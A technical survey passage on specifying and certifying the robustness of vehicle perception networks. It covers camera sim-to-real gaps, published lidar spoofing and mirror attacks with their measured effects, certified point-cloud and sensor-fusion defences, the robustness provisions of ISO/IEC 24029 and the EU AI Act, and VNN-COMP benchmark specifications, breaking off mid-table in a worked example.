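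To measure the gap, one could photograph the scene from known poses, render the same views and compare the images. The specification could then include the difference as an extra term e:

S = { g(s, z) + e : s and z within stated ranges, ‖e‖ ≤ ε }

where g is the renderer, s the state and z any latent variables. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, prove that this is enough. If every real image lies within ε of some generated image for the same state, the real vehicle can reach only states in the computed set. They tested controllers in two simulators and on a model car in a miniature city, and adapted the car's image generator with 400 labelled photographs. But Ma and colleagues report no value for ε, so nobody can tell whether the condition holds for the car.

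The term e is a norm ball, and it brings back the difficulty the renderer was meant to remove. For the braking car, a mean squared error of 0.0080 means a root-mean-square error of 0.089 per pixel. The largest error in an image is at least that big, so an L∞ ball would need a radius of at least 23/255 to cover an image with average error. That is nearly three times 8/255, a radius at which even a network trained for certification did poorly. The ball also adds 9,216 free inputs to the original two.

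As with classifiers, a large enough radius can make the requirement impossible to satisfy. On a runway, the balls around the images from two positions may overlap even though one position requires steering left and the other requires steering right.

Much of the gap has known causes that a specification can model separately. It can include a small misalignment between the photograph and the rendered view in the range of poses, and represent a difference in exposure with a gain and an offset, so that the ball has to cover only what remains. Another option is to measure the gap in the controller's output. In the braking benchmark, the commands for generated and simulator images differ by 0.025 on average, which changes the speed by about 0.02 m/s per step with k = 9. Widening the range of commands to cover the difference adds one uncertain number per step instead of thousands. However, a proof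 would need the largest difference rather than the average, and a new measurement for every controller.

Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on the difference between real and simulated paths as future work. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a bound of this kind on the gap between simulated and real motion. The bound varies with the state and the control input, and has a stated probability of error.

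Any such measurement uses a finite sample. If 400 photographs and a new one come from the same conditions, the chance that the new one has the largest gap is at most 1 in 401. At 30 images per second, that allows four or five violations a minute on average. The calculation also fails if conditions change. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) describes this problem for spacecraft, where reliable position labels exist only for synthetic images. Error limits set on those images are too small for real ones, and the system's output does not show this.

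Direct evidence from physical cameras is scarce. Li and colleagues compared their bounds with sampled renderings, and the frames that Geng and colleagues call the "real camera" come from simulators. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) did use a physical sensor in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*. They derive their renderer from the camera's geometry and the known outline of a flat object, such as a stop sign made of eight polygons, instead of learning it. The network estimates the camera's pose, and its error is guaranteed to stay within a limit as long as the whole object is visible and the pixels of the observed image differ from the rendered one by no more than a set amount. The errors stayed within that limit on images of a traffic sign from an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full pictures. This is encouraging,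 but the images are black and white, so the renderer doesn't have to reproduce colour, shading or texture.

### Sensor effects that renderers leave out

AbstractSplat describes its camera by a pose, a focal length and an image centre. A real camera also changes the image while recording and processing it. The models in the section on light can represent exposure and blur, but several other effects need different treatment.

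**Rolling shutter.** Recording an image row by row turns flicker into bands, and it also means that a moving camera captures each row from a slightly different pose. If a car turns at 30 degrees per second and the camera takes 20 milliseconds to read the image, the camera has turned 0.6 degrees between the first row and the last. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vertical pole that spans the image leans by about 10 pixels. For a static scene, separate limits for each pixel cover this if the pose range includes the whole movement during readout, because every row then comes from some pose in the range. But a car at 50 km/h travels 28 centimetres in 20 milliseconds, and AbstractSplat needed 45 minutes for movements of 10 centimetres around the bulldozer. Tighter bounds that assume a single pose for the whole image would no longer be valid.

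**Noise.** Light arrives in discrete packets, so even a perfect sensor gives slightly different readings of the same scene. A pixel that collects 10,000 electrons varies by about 100, or 1%. At night, the camera may amplify the signal so that 100 electrons count as full brightness, and a pixel at that level varies by about 10 electrons, or 10%. A noise ball measured in daylight would be far too small at night. This problem is easy to miss in small images, because reducing 200×360 pixels to 8×16 by plain averaging combines about 560 readings into each value and cuts the noise by a factor of 24.

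Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and software estimates the other two values from neighbouring pixels. If a pixel without a red reading lies between red readings of 0 and 1, simple averaging gives 0.5. At a sharp black-white edge the true value is 0 or 1, so a norm ball that covers the error needs a radius of at least 0.5, half the full range of pixel values. Simple averaging is linear, however, so a layer between the renderer and the network can reproduce it exactly. Commercial cameras often use more complicated rules that estimate values along edges in the image. A verifier would have to consider each direction these rules could choose, and the manufacturer would have to disclose the rules.

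JPEG compression converts each 8×8 block of pixels into 64 wave patterns and rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step. The rounding is awkward to verify because it is discontinuous, but it changes each strength by at most half a step. A specification can therefore let the 64 strengths vary within those limits, which keeps the errors in the form that JPEG produces. If every step is 10 on the 8-bit scale, the typical error per pixel is at most 5/255, though single pixels can change more. Video compression also reuses parts of earlier frames, so the image depends on the vehicle's recent path as well as its current state. The function P(s) in the control loop would then need those frames as additional inputs.

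## False and missing points in lidar data

Many automated vehicles carry lidar as well as cameras. A lidar emits a short pulse of infrared laser light in a known direction and times the reflection. The light travels to the object and back, so a reflection that arrives after a time t means a range of

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. A delay of 100 nanoseconds therefore means 15 metres. The range and the direction of the pulse together give a point in space. Repeating the measurement in thousands of directions gives a point cloud, and most sensors produce ten to twenty of these per second.

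The formula assumes that the sensor detects its own light and that the light travelled straight to the object and back. In lidar spoofing, an attacker aims a laser at the sensor, which records the attacker's pulses as reflections of its own. An injection attack adds points where there is no object. A removal attack replaces the points on a real object with scattered points, or with points at ranges so short that the sensor discards them. Mirrors can produce similar effects without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) manipulates the sensor's output with electromagnetic interference.

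### A specification for beams

The norm ball for a point cloud lets each point move by up to a distance ε. This suits measurement noise, where a timing error of 0.13 nanoseconds moves a point by 2 centimetres, but not spoofing. Adding or removing a point changes the size of the input, so the two clouds can't be compared coordinate by coordinate. An attacker who replaces a reflection can put the new point almost anywhere along the beam. If the sensor's range is 1 to 100 metres, a point at 15 metres could move by 85. A ball with that radius would also let every other point move 85 metres in any direction, including sideways, where the sensor sent no pulse.

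A better specification treats the scan as a list with one entry per beam. The entry xᵢ is the measured range, or ∅ if no reflection came back. The perturbation set is then

S(x) = { x′ : x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every beam i outside A, and x′ᵢ ∈ [d_min, d_max] ∪ {∅} for every beam i in A }

where A can be any set of at most k beams within a sector of width φ. The list always has the same length. An added point changes an entry from ∅ to a range, and a removed point does the reverse. This is the lidar counterpart of the patch specification for images.

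The set is an outer approximation because few attackers can choose every range freely. Realistic values for k and φ have to come from experiments.

### How many points an attacker can inject

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) report in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* that early injection attacks grew from 10 false points in 2017 to 60 in the 2019 attack by Cao and colleagues and 200 in 2020. A car close ahead produces about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so these attacks could not imitate one and instead relied on patterns that exploited weaknesses in the object detector. They all targeted the same sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016.

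Sato and colleagues obtained nine lidars and improved the attack equipment. The table shows how many points they injected into seven of the sensors in stationary tests. A sensor with random timing varies the time of each pulse unpredictably. A sensor with a fingerprint puts a pattern in its pulses and checks for that pattern in the reflection.

| Sensor | Protection | Points injected | Width of sector | Attacker can choose the shape |
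|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 83° | Yes |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 9,711 | 73° | No |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 0.7° | No |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 34° | No |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | 103° | No |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | 82° | No |
| Hesai XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 | 70° | No |

On the VLP-16 lidar, the attack controlled 98.5% of the measurements in its sector. The spoofed points were within about 10 centimetres of their intended positions in a single scan, with a further error of about 35 centimetres between scans. This is accurate enough to form the shape of a car or a person, so the attacker no longer needs to exploit a weakness in the detector. The VLP-32c fires two pulses at once, and both points in each injected pair have the same range, so the attacker can't form most shapes.

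Random timing always prevented the attacker from choosing what shape the false points formed, because an attacker who does not know when the lidar will fire cannot control the range at which a point appears. The number of false points the attacker could still inject ranged from 28 on one sensor to 19,182 on another. Manufacturers added both protections to stop lidars from interfering with each other, and some sensors vary their timing too little to resist a deliberate attack.

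Scattered points can hide a car even though they don't look like one. Sato and colleagues also describe a removal attack that doesn't require knowing the sensor's timing. It removed more than 5,000 points from a 10-by-10-metre area, enough to hide five cars.

These are measurements of sensors, and the effect on a vehicle also depends on the rest of the system. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) conclude that spoofing an object within 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and robust detectors. They consider spoofing a moving object at medium range more practical. The vehicle's software could brake hard because it predicts that the false object will cross the vehicle's path, even though the object never comes close.

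### Removal and injection at driving speed

Until 2025, the fastest vehicle in a published spoofing test was moving at 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues then tested attacks at up to 60 km/h on a private road. A human drove the car, which had a lidar on its roof, towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attack began at a distance of about 110 metres.

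The table shows the removal attack's success rate at 60 km/h on two sensors, one with random timing and one with a fingerprint. For comparison, it also shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian without an attack. All figures are percentages.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack success | Horizon, missed without attack | AT128, attack success | AT128, missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
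| 50–60 m | 100 | 6 | 100 | 0 |
| 40–50 m | 100 | 11 | 100 | 30 |
| 30–40 m | 100 | 0 | 87 | 47 |
| 20–30 m | 96 | 0 | 50 | 51 |
| 10–20 m | 85 | 0 | 72 | 50 |
| 0–10 m | 85 | 50 | 27 | 68 |

In the Horizon results, the detector found the pedestrian in every frame between 10 and 40 metres when there was no attack. Under attack, it found the pedestrian in almost no frames beyond 20 metres. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers during the reaction time, so it cannot stop in time if it first detects someone at 20 metres.

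The AT128 results are harder to interpret because, at 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The attack had no apparent effect at that distance, but it clearly had one beyond 40 metres. In stationary tests, the new removal attack removed at least 96% of the points within a sector 20 degrees wide, despite fingerprinting. Fingerprinting had looked like the best protection because the older removal attack removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted sensors. More complex fingerprints need more laser power, but eye safety limits how much a sensor can use.

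The injection test used a VLP-32c lidar, whose timing is predictable. At 60 km/h, the attack placed an average of 1,016 points on a false wall 20 to 30 metres ahead, but only 410 on one within 10 metres.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source self-driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 metres from an inflatable car when it was not under attack, but the removal attack made it hit the car at up to 5 km/h. In the injection test, it was travelling at 15 km/h and stopped for a wall that did not exist. The tests show reliable removal at 60 km/h and a crash at walking pace, but they do not show a self-driving vehicle crashing at high speed. They took place on a flat, straight road, and the attackers knew the height of the lidar.

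### Mirrors

A mirror deceives a lidar with the sensor's own light. If a pulse hits a mirror, continues to another surface and returns the same way, the sensor places the point straight ahead, behind the mirror, at a distance of

d = (distance from lidar to mirror) + (distance from mirror to surface)

If a lidar beam hits a mirror 5 metres ahead and reflects onto a wall 3 metres from the mirror, the sensor records the wall as 8 metres ahead. If the reflected light doesn't return, the sensor records nothing in the mirror's direction.

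Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested whether mirrors could cause missing and false points outdoors, using an Ouster OS1-128. A traffic cone 4 metres in front of a stationary car disappeared from the point cloud when a 60×40-centimetre mirror stood in front of it, at every angle they tried. In a second test, mirror tiles at the side of a junction created a false object. Autoware's detector labelled it a vehicle, with 65% confidence for four tiles and 74% for six. The car, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped for the false object. In a simulator, a following car then hit the stopped car from behind.

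Random timing and fingerprints should not help against a mirror, because it reflects the sensor's own pulse. But a mirror can produce a much smaller set of false scans than a laser can, because its position, angle and size, together with the surroundings, determine every false point. A specification could limit the mirror's position, angle and size and compute the beams from them, but it would need a model of the scene, including surfaces that the lidar's beams reach only by way of the mirror.

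### False positions

A vehicle also uses lidar to locate itself. In scan matching, software compares each scan with a map or earlier scans and finds the position and orientation that align them best. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, attacked three such programs on a real ground vehicle fitted with a VLP-32c lidar, from up to 50 metres away. The table gives the resulting error in the estimated path, in metres.

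| Program | Removal | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 | 2.8 |

The abstract gives errors of more than 4.2 metres for all three programs, but this is true only of removal. Even an error of 2.8 metres is far more than the attacker needs, because according to Nagata and colleagues, a car touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres on a local road or 0.74 metres on a motorway.

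The vehicle relied on lidar alone to determine its position, and the researchers limited the lidar's range to 50 metres to create places where it was vulnerable. In their simulations, errors were mostly below half a metre where useful landmarks lay in many directions, so a car between buildings seemed fairly safe. Errors rose sharply where most landmarks lay within the attacked sector.

In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) challenge that conclusion with a false wall whose distance keeps changing. In simulated attacks on recorded drives through a university campus, this wall caused an error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of trials, compared with 22.8% for a stationary wall. Two of the three programs also used an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. In a real indoor test with a VLP-16, the success rate was close to 100%. However, each recording supplied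 100 trials that differed only in the program's random starting values, so this figure is weak evidence of how often the attack would work elsewhere.

The same paper proposes a defence that compares the motion estimated from the lidar with the motion estimated from inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect. When the two estimates differ too much, the vehicle ignores the lidar and navigates with the inertial sensors until the attack ends. The defence was tested only in simulation, where 96% of its alarms were correct and it detected 97% of the errors caused by spoofing. Position estimates from inertial sensors drift, so a long attack could still push the vehicle past the 0.29-metre limit.

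Another detection method looks for signs of spoofing in the lidar's raw signal. Nagata and colleagues attribute it to Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, and point out that commercial sensors rarely make this signal available. Neither method comes with a proof.

The sector limit in the specification suggests a way to get one. Suppose the software estimates the position nine times, each time from a different 40-degree slice of the scan, and takes the median of each coordinate. A spoofed sector 103 degrees wide, the largest on the Horizon, overlaps at most four slices. The other five estimates are correct to within some error, and the median of all nine must lie within the range of those five. The attacker therefore cannot push the result beyond that error. However, a single slice may show only an open field or one long wall, which is not enough to fix a position.

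### Certificates for rotated point clouds

The first verifier for point-cloud networks was 3DCertify, which Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues published in 2021. It covers rotation, twisting and similar transformations of the whole cloud. A rotation by θ about the vertical axis moves a point from (x, y, z) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ, z)

Unlike an image, a point cloud needs no interpolation after a rotation, so each point's coordinates vary smoothly with the angle. 3DCertify encloses each coordinate using a first-order Taylor approximation, which is a straight line plus a bound on the remaining error. For a point 10 metres ahead and a rotation of up to 5 degrees either way, the sideways coordinate varies by up to 0.87 metres in each direction. The line 10θ, with θ in radians, is within half a centimetre of the true value throughout that range.

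The verifier also needs tight bounds for max pooling, the step in which a typical point-cloud network takes the highest value of each feature over all the points. With such bounds, 3DCertify certified 95.7% of its test clouds for rotations of up to 60 degrees. Each cloud represented a single computer-drawn object. A real lidar captures only the near side of a car, so it would record different surfaces after the car turned.

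Max pooling also makes this approach hard to extend to spoofing, because one false point can raise the maximum of many features at once. If the point can lie anywhere along a beam, the verifier has to allow for the highest value each feature can take along that beam.

### Certificates from random samples and groups

PointGuard, which Hongbin Liu, Jinyuan Jia and Neil Gong published in 2021, covers added, deleted and moved points. It draws many small random samples from the point cloud, classifies each sample and returns the majority label.

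Suppose that the original cloud has n points, each sample has s points, and an attacker adds k false ones. The share of samples that contain no false point is approximately

q = (n / (n + k))ˢ

These samples vote exactly as samples from the original cloud would. In the worst case, all the others vote for the runner-up. If the winner had a share p₁ of the original vote and the runner-up had p₂, the label cannot change as long as

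q · p₁ > q · p₂ + (1 − q)

For a car with 2,000 points, samples of 16 points, p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, this holds for up to 81 added points. For deleted points, q is the share of the original samples that contain none of them, and the condition becomes p₁ − p₂ > 1 − q. For the same car, this holds for up to about 267 deletions. Deletion is easier to certify because it only removes votes, while an added point also creates new samples that the attacker can influence. As with randomised smoothing, the certificate is statistical.

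PointCert, which Jinghuai Zhang and colleagues published in 2023, gives a deterministic certificate. It divides the points into separate groups, and each group casts one vote. The coordinates of a point alone determine its group, so an added point can't move any of the others. Each added or deleted point therefore affects one vote, and the counting argument for image patches applies:

lead > 2k

Suppose the 2,000 points fall into 400 groups of about five, and "car" wins by 350 votes to 30. With this lead of 320, the certificate covers up to 159 added or deleted points. It covers only 79 moved points, because a moved point leaves one group and joins another, and so can change two votes. More groups allow a larger lead, but the network has to recognise a car from fewer points in each group.

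### Certified points and injected points

The table compares these two examples with the attacks. The examples are illustrative calculations, not measured results, but they show the scale of the problem.

| Attack | Points injected | Within 81 (random samples) | Within 159 (groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouster OS1-32, stationary | 28 | Yes | Yes |
| Hesai XT32, stationary | 113 | No | Yes |
| Intel L515, stationary | 321 | No | No |
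| VLP-32c at 60 km/h | 1,016 | No | No |
| Robosense Helios, stationary | 3,203 | No | No |
| VLP-16, stationary | 6,523 | No | No |
| Livox Horizon, stationary | 19,182 | No | No |

Better networks would not close most of this gap. Even if a network could recognise a car from a single point, 2,000 points could fill at most 2,000 groups, so the grouping method could never cover more than 999 added points. No method of any kind could withstand 2,000 added points on both a 2,000-point car and a 2,000-point wall, because an attacker could add each object's points to the other and produce the same combined cloud, which the classifier would have to label both "car" and "wall".

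However, the table overstates how many false points a certificate must cover for sensors with random timing or fingerprints. These points are scattered over the whole sector, and a certificate for one object only has to cover those that land among the object's own points. If the XT32's 113 false points were spread evenly over 70 degrees, about 24 would fall in the 15 degrees that a nearby car occupies. Both examples cover that many. Good protection in the sensor can therefore make an attack small enough for a certificate to cover, but attacks on the VLP-16 and the Horizon remain too large.

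These classifiers only work on an object that has already been cut out of the full scan. A certificate for a classifier therefore does not cover an attack that makes the vehicle cut out the wrong points or miss the object.

In the road tests at 60 km/h, the removal attack erased at least 97% of the pedestrian's points beyond 20 metres from the Horizon lidar's scans, and often all of them. If an attacker can replace every measurement in a sector, the scan can be identical whether or not a person is there. No network that receives only this scan can be correct in both cases, so a specification that requires it to detect the person is impossible to satisfy.

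The specification could instead require the network to detect the person or report that the sector is unreliable. Sato and colleagues believe the scattered points of a removal attack should be easy to recognise, and suggest that the vehicle slow down when it detects them. A network could at least meet this requirement under a removal attack, but the requirement does not help against an attacker who can fake a convincing empty road or car, as on the VLP-16.

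### Camera and lidar together

A second kind of sensor can resolve cases that lidar alone cannot. COMMIT, which Zijian Huang and colleagues published in 2024, was the first certification method for systems that combine cameras and lidar. It applies randomised smoothing to both inputs, with separate amounts of noise for pixel values and point coordinates. For a simple classifier, such a certificate has the form

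√( (‖Δ_image‖₂ / σ_image)² + (‖Δ_points‖₂ / σ_points)² ) < ½ (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where each Δ is the change in one input and each σ is the standard deviation of its noise. COMMIT extends the idea to object detection. It divides a range of rotations or shifts into small cells and certifies each one, including how well the detected box overlaps the true one. In tests in a driving simulator, certification rates for combined systems were up to 48.39% higher than for systems with one kind of sensor.

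These certificates cover objects that turn or move, but not spoofing. With p₁ = 0.99, p₂ = 0.01 and coordinate noise of 20 centimetres, the formula allows a single point to move by at most 47 centimetres, even if nothing else changes. An attacker's pulse moves a point farther than that if it shifts the measured time by more than about 3 nanoseconds.

MMCert, which Yanting Wang and colleagues also published in 2024, is closer to the beam specification. It limits how many entries of each input may change, such as pixels in a colour image and in a depth image, but not the size of each change. Like PointGuard, it votes over random samples, but it draws them separately from each input. The number of changes is again the problem. On the VLP-16, 6,523 beams are about 23% of a full turn. A sample of three random beams would avoid all of them only 46% of the time, and the vote requires more than half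 of the samples to be unaffected. A certificate against that attack could therefore use at most two beams per sample.

A simple rule for combining the sensors can give a stronger guarantee. If the vehicle treats an object as real whenever either the camera or the lidar detects it, no attack on the lidar can hide a person whom the camera detects. This holds however many points the attacker removes, and proving it requires no analysis of the lidar network. However, the vehicle would also treat every false wall in the lidar data as real. Requiring both sensors to detect an object would prevent this, but it would let the attacker hide people by removing lidar points.

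With radar as a third sensor, the vehicle could decide by majority vote whether an object is present. An attack on the lidar alone could then neither hide an object that the camera and radar both detect nor create one that neither of them detects. This guarantee depends on how well the other two sensors work. If each misses a pedestrian 10% of the time, independently of the other, both detect the pedestrian in only 81% of cases. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker leaves the camera and radar alone, but the stickers and infrared patterns described earlier show that cameras can be attacked too.

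## What the standards ask for

Researchers chose the perturbation sets in the experiments described so far, often picking ones their tools could handle. A manufacturer that relies on a certificate has to justify that choice to customers and regulators. The nearest thing to common rules is ISO/IEC 24029, a series from two international standards bodies. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers formal methods.

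### Attributes and proxies

Part 2 ties robustness to a domain, which it defines as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". In one example, a system that captures faces, the attributes include a face size of at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face visible, and a camera angle beyond which performance declines.

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under Part 2, a domain shall have clearly defined attributes, but the robustness specification only should put bounds on them. For example, "the camera turns by at most two degrees" gives an attribute and its bound.

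These clauses neither require nor exclude norm balls. The standard lists "the intensity of some pixels" as an example of an attribute, alongside the shape of an object. A developer could treat all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image as attributes, bound each one to within 8/255 of the original, and satisfy the wording. The term "bounded domain" does not narrow the choice, because the standard defines it as a set with a finite number of members. Even the set of all 8-bit colour images of that size qualifies, with about 10^7,398 members.

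For physical changes, the most important passage concerns the weather, pollution and lighting that a self-driving car encounters. ISO/IEC allows developers to verify robustness to such conditions with "relevant proxy specifications". A proxy is a perturbation set that stands in for the real change. The clauses on proxies and domains do not explain what makes a proxy relevant or what evidence should support it. This is a serious gap, because a proof for the proxy covers the real change only if

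{ images the camera records while the attributes stay within their bounds } ⊆ S(x)

where S(x) is the proxy's perturbation set and ⊆ means "is contained in". The 8/255 ball meets this condition for faint sensor noise. For a passing cloud it does not, so a proof over the ball would not cover the cloud. Yet a developer could describe both as verification against a proxy.

The standard's example has the same ambiguity. It describes a local robustness property in which an image of a car keeps its label when the image is rotated by at most 5 degrees. The example defines the image change precisely but does not specify which camera movement the rotation represents. The rotation matches a camera that rolls, not one that moves around the car.

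ISO/IEC acknowledges that a local property covers only one test image, whereas global properties hold for all valid inputs and are easier to write when each input has a meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance. A single pixel value has no such meaning. This is a good argument for stating bounds on angles, distances and light levels, although the standard does not include it.

### The other parts of the series

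Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series (2021) is an overview, published as a technical report, and sets no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which nobody could verify, but it also warns that robustness goals need to be well defined. It gives robustness to inputs unlike those in the training data as an example of a poor goal.

Part 1 comes close to the containment condition. When conditions change, evaluators who use formal methods are to ask whether the new conditions still belong to the domain where the properties are provable. A justification for a proxy would have to answer the same question.

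An annex to the report covers data perturbation. ISO/IEC lists seven examples for images:

- homogeneous noise
- brightening
- vibration and rotation
- atmospheric turbulence
- blurring
- blooming, in which light from an overexposed spot spills into neighbouring pixels
- smear, in which a bright light leaves a streak across the image

Of the changes listed, only noise resembles a perturbation within a norm ball. The rest are physical effects that move content or change many pixels together. The list omits stickers and changes in camera position. Because the annex is informative, it gives developers examples to consider but does not require them to test any.

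Part 3 will cover statistical methods. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025), dated 8 December, is more explicit about where perturbations should come from. Developers first specify the perturbations that the system must withstand, based on its intended domain. They should formally describe and justify the type, variability and intensity of these perturbations. They shall also document the domain and its attributes, which for a car means breaking the environment down into weather, lighting and road conditions. The draft adds a second process that uses failures in the field to identify kinds of perturbation that nobody had listed.

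Two other requirements in the draft would change common research practice. Developers would have to test each perturbation separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. Durand and colleagues, for example, varied only one camera movement at a time. After deployment, developers would have to collect representative data regularly and repeat the assessment.

The draft is much weaker on attacks. It defines adversarial examples as inputs with "slight perturbations" designed to cause an incorrect response, and suggests measuring adversarial robustness as the error rate under a "fixed maximum input perturbation". Its example methods for introducing such perturbations include two standard attacks that, in their usual form, search a norm ball. The simpler one, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the network's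 error. The other, Projected Gradient Descent, takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

A black and white sticker on a stop sign fits this definition poorly. Someone could call it slight because it changes few pixels, but it changes them by most of the available range and anyone can see it. Another passage in the draft has a better definition, which describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to deceive the network and gives slight perturbations as one instance. Using that definition throughout and requiring developers to state the perturbation set for each attack would solve most of the problem.

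Voting on the ISO/IEC draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, which lists no later stage. The wording can still change before publication.

IEEE's *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition* (2023) also separates ordinary changes from attacks. It provides test specifications for common image corruptions and for adversarial attacks.

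### Law and vehicle safety

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed to make the model err. This description covers visible stickers and infrared patterns as well as faint noise. The article specifies no norm, radius or perturbation set.

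Harmonised standards are meant to supply that kind of technical detail. A developer who follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations, adopted Part 1 of the ISO/IEC series in December 2023, but only as a technical report, which does not create that presumption.

Article 15 affects cars and aircraft only indirectly. The EU approves these products under separate laws, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts AI rules under those laws.

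ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but cannot handle the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. It excludes cybersecurity threats. The standard therefore covers a tree's shadow on a sign but not a shadow projected by an attacker, even if both produce the same pixels. A perturbation set does not distinguish between these causes, so one certificate could serve as evidence for both safety and security.

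### How verifiers receive a specification

Researchers pass specifications to verification tools in a format called VNN-LIB. Each query lists assertions that describe a counterexample. If no input satisfies them all, the network is robust. For an L∞ ball around a 32×32 colour image, the query contains a lower and an upper limit for each of the 3,072 values, followed by the condition that some other class scores at least as high as the correct one.

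*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version of the format with a precise syntax and meaning. Both versions provide addition, subtraction, multiplication, comparisons, "and" and "or". With these, a user can specify a uniform brightening by requiring every pixel to rise by the same amount as the first, but cannot specify a rotation directly because the format has no sines or cosines and no variable for the angle.

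The usual solution is to put the formula into the network. For example, a benchmark on power grids needs trigonometric functions to check electrical constraints, so its proposers built them into the network file. The layers for brightness and blur described earlier work the same way. The disadvantage is that the tool verifies a different file from the one that runs in the product, as Roy and colleagues point out for merged networks.

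Version 2.0 removes this disadvantage by allowing several networks in one query. A camera model and the deployed classifier can stay in separate files, with assertions that connect the camera model's output to the classifier's input. The new version also requires users to declare the type of number the network uses. If they choose "real", the verifier can ignore rounding errors in computer arithmetic, at the risk of an incorrect proof.

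Neither version has a field for physical units or for the reason behind a limit. A file with pixel limits derived from a simulated camera movement has the same form as one with arbitrary limits. The justification for a proxy therefore has to go in a separate document.

### Input sets in the 2025 competition

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. About 13 of them involve images of objects or scenes, not counting synthetic tests, malware detection and a benchmark assembled from earlier ones. The table shows seven of the 13.

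| Benchmark | Task | Numbers that vary | Perturbation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Classify CIFAR-10 photographs | 3,072 | L∞ ball of radius 1/255 |
| VGGNet16 | Classify ImageNet photographs | Up to 150,528 | Limits on one pixel, several or all |
| Traffic signs | Classify German signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | L∞ balls of radius 1 to 15, apparently in 8-bit steps |
| MetaRoom | Classify objects in a simulated room | 5,376 | Pixel limits derived from camera movement |
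| Distribution shift | Classify slanted handwritten digits | 8 | A ball around the inputs of an image generator |
| cGAN | Estimate the distance to a car | 5 | Limits on the distance and four generator inputs |
| LinearizeNN | Steer a taxiing aircraft | 4 | Limits on position, heading and two generator inputs |

Seven of the 13 benchmarks use norm balls or similar limits on individual pixels. An eighth, from Collins Aerospace, probably does too, because it has 1.2 million varying inputs, as many as a 640×640 colour image has values. Of the other five, four vary only a few numbers. These are the last three in the table and CCTSDB, which is named after a collection of Chinese traffic signs and has two inputs. The fifth, MetaRoom, starts from a physical movement but gives the verifier a box.

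The teams in the competition do not seem to avoid the alternatives to pixel limits. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it. Four of the five alternatives are in that track, compared with three of the eight benchmarks that use pixel limits. A benchmark with only a few varying inputs is probably easier for many tools.

The alternatives provide less evidence about real cameras than their descriptions suggest. The distribution-shift benchmark uses a neural network to produce slanted digits, although a slant is a shear, which has an exact formula. A proof therefore covers only the slants that the network can produce. The cGAN benchmark checks whether the distance estimated from a generated picture matches the distance given to the generator. LinearizeNN checks whether the taxiing controller of Katz and colleagues stays close to a simpler linear model. None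 of the three shows that its perturbation set contains what a physical camera would record.

The traffic-sign benchmark is the closest to a real product, and it uses only norm balls. Its proposers say that occlusion, shade, faded colours and changes of perspective make signs hard to recognise, but the 45 queries test five radii for each of three photographs on each of three networks.

### A worked specification for a speed-limit sign

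The following example specifies robustness for a sign recogniser using attributes of the environment. The numbers are illustrative.

A car's camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels photographs a 30 km/h sign from 20 metres directly in front. The sign is 60 centimetres wide, so it is 30 pixels wide in a 32×32 crop of the photograph x. The classifier distinguishes 43 kinds of sign, and the specification allows five attributes to vary.

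| Attribute | Bounds | Reason | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain α | 0.8 to 1.2 | Changes of exposure | A value of 0.8 changes by 0.16 |
| Offset β | 0 to 0.1 | Thin, even haze | Every value rises by 0.1 |
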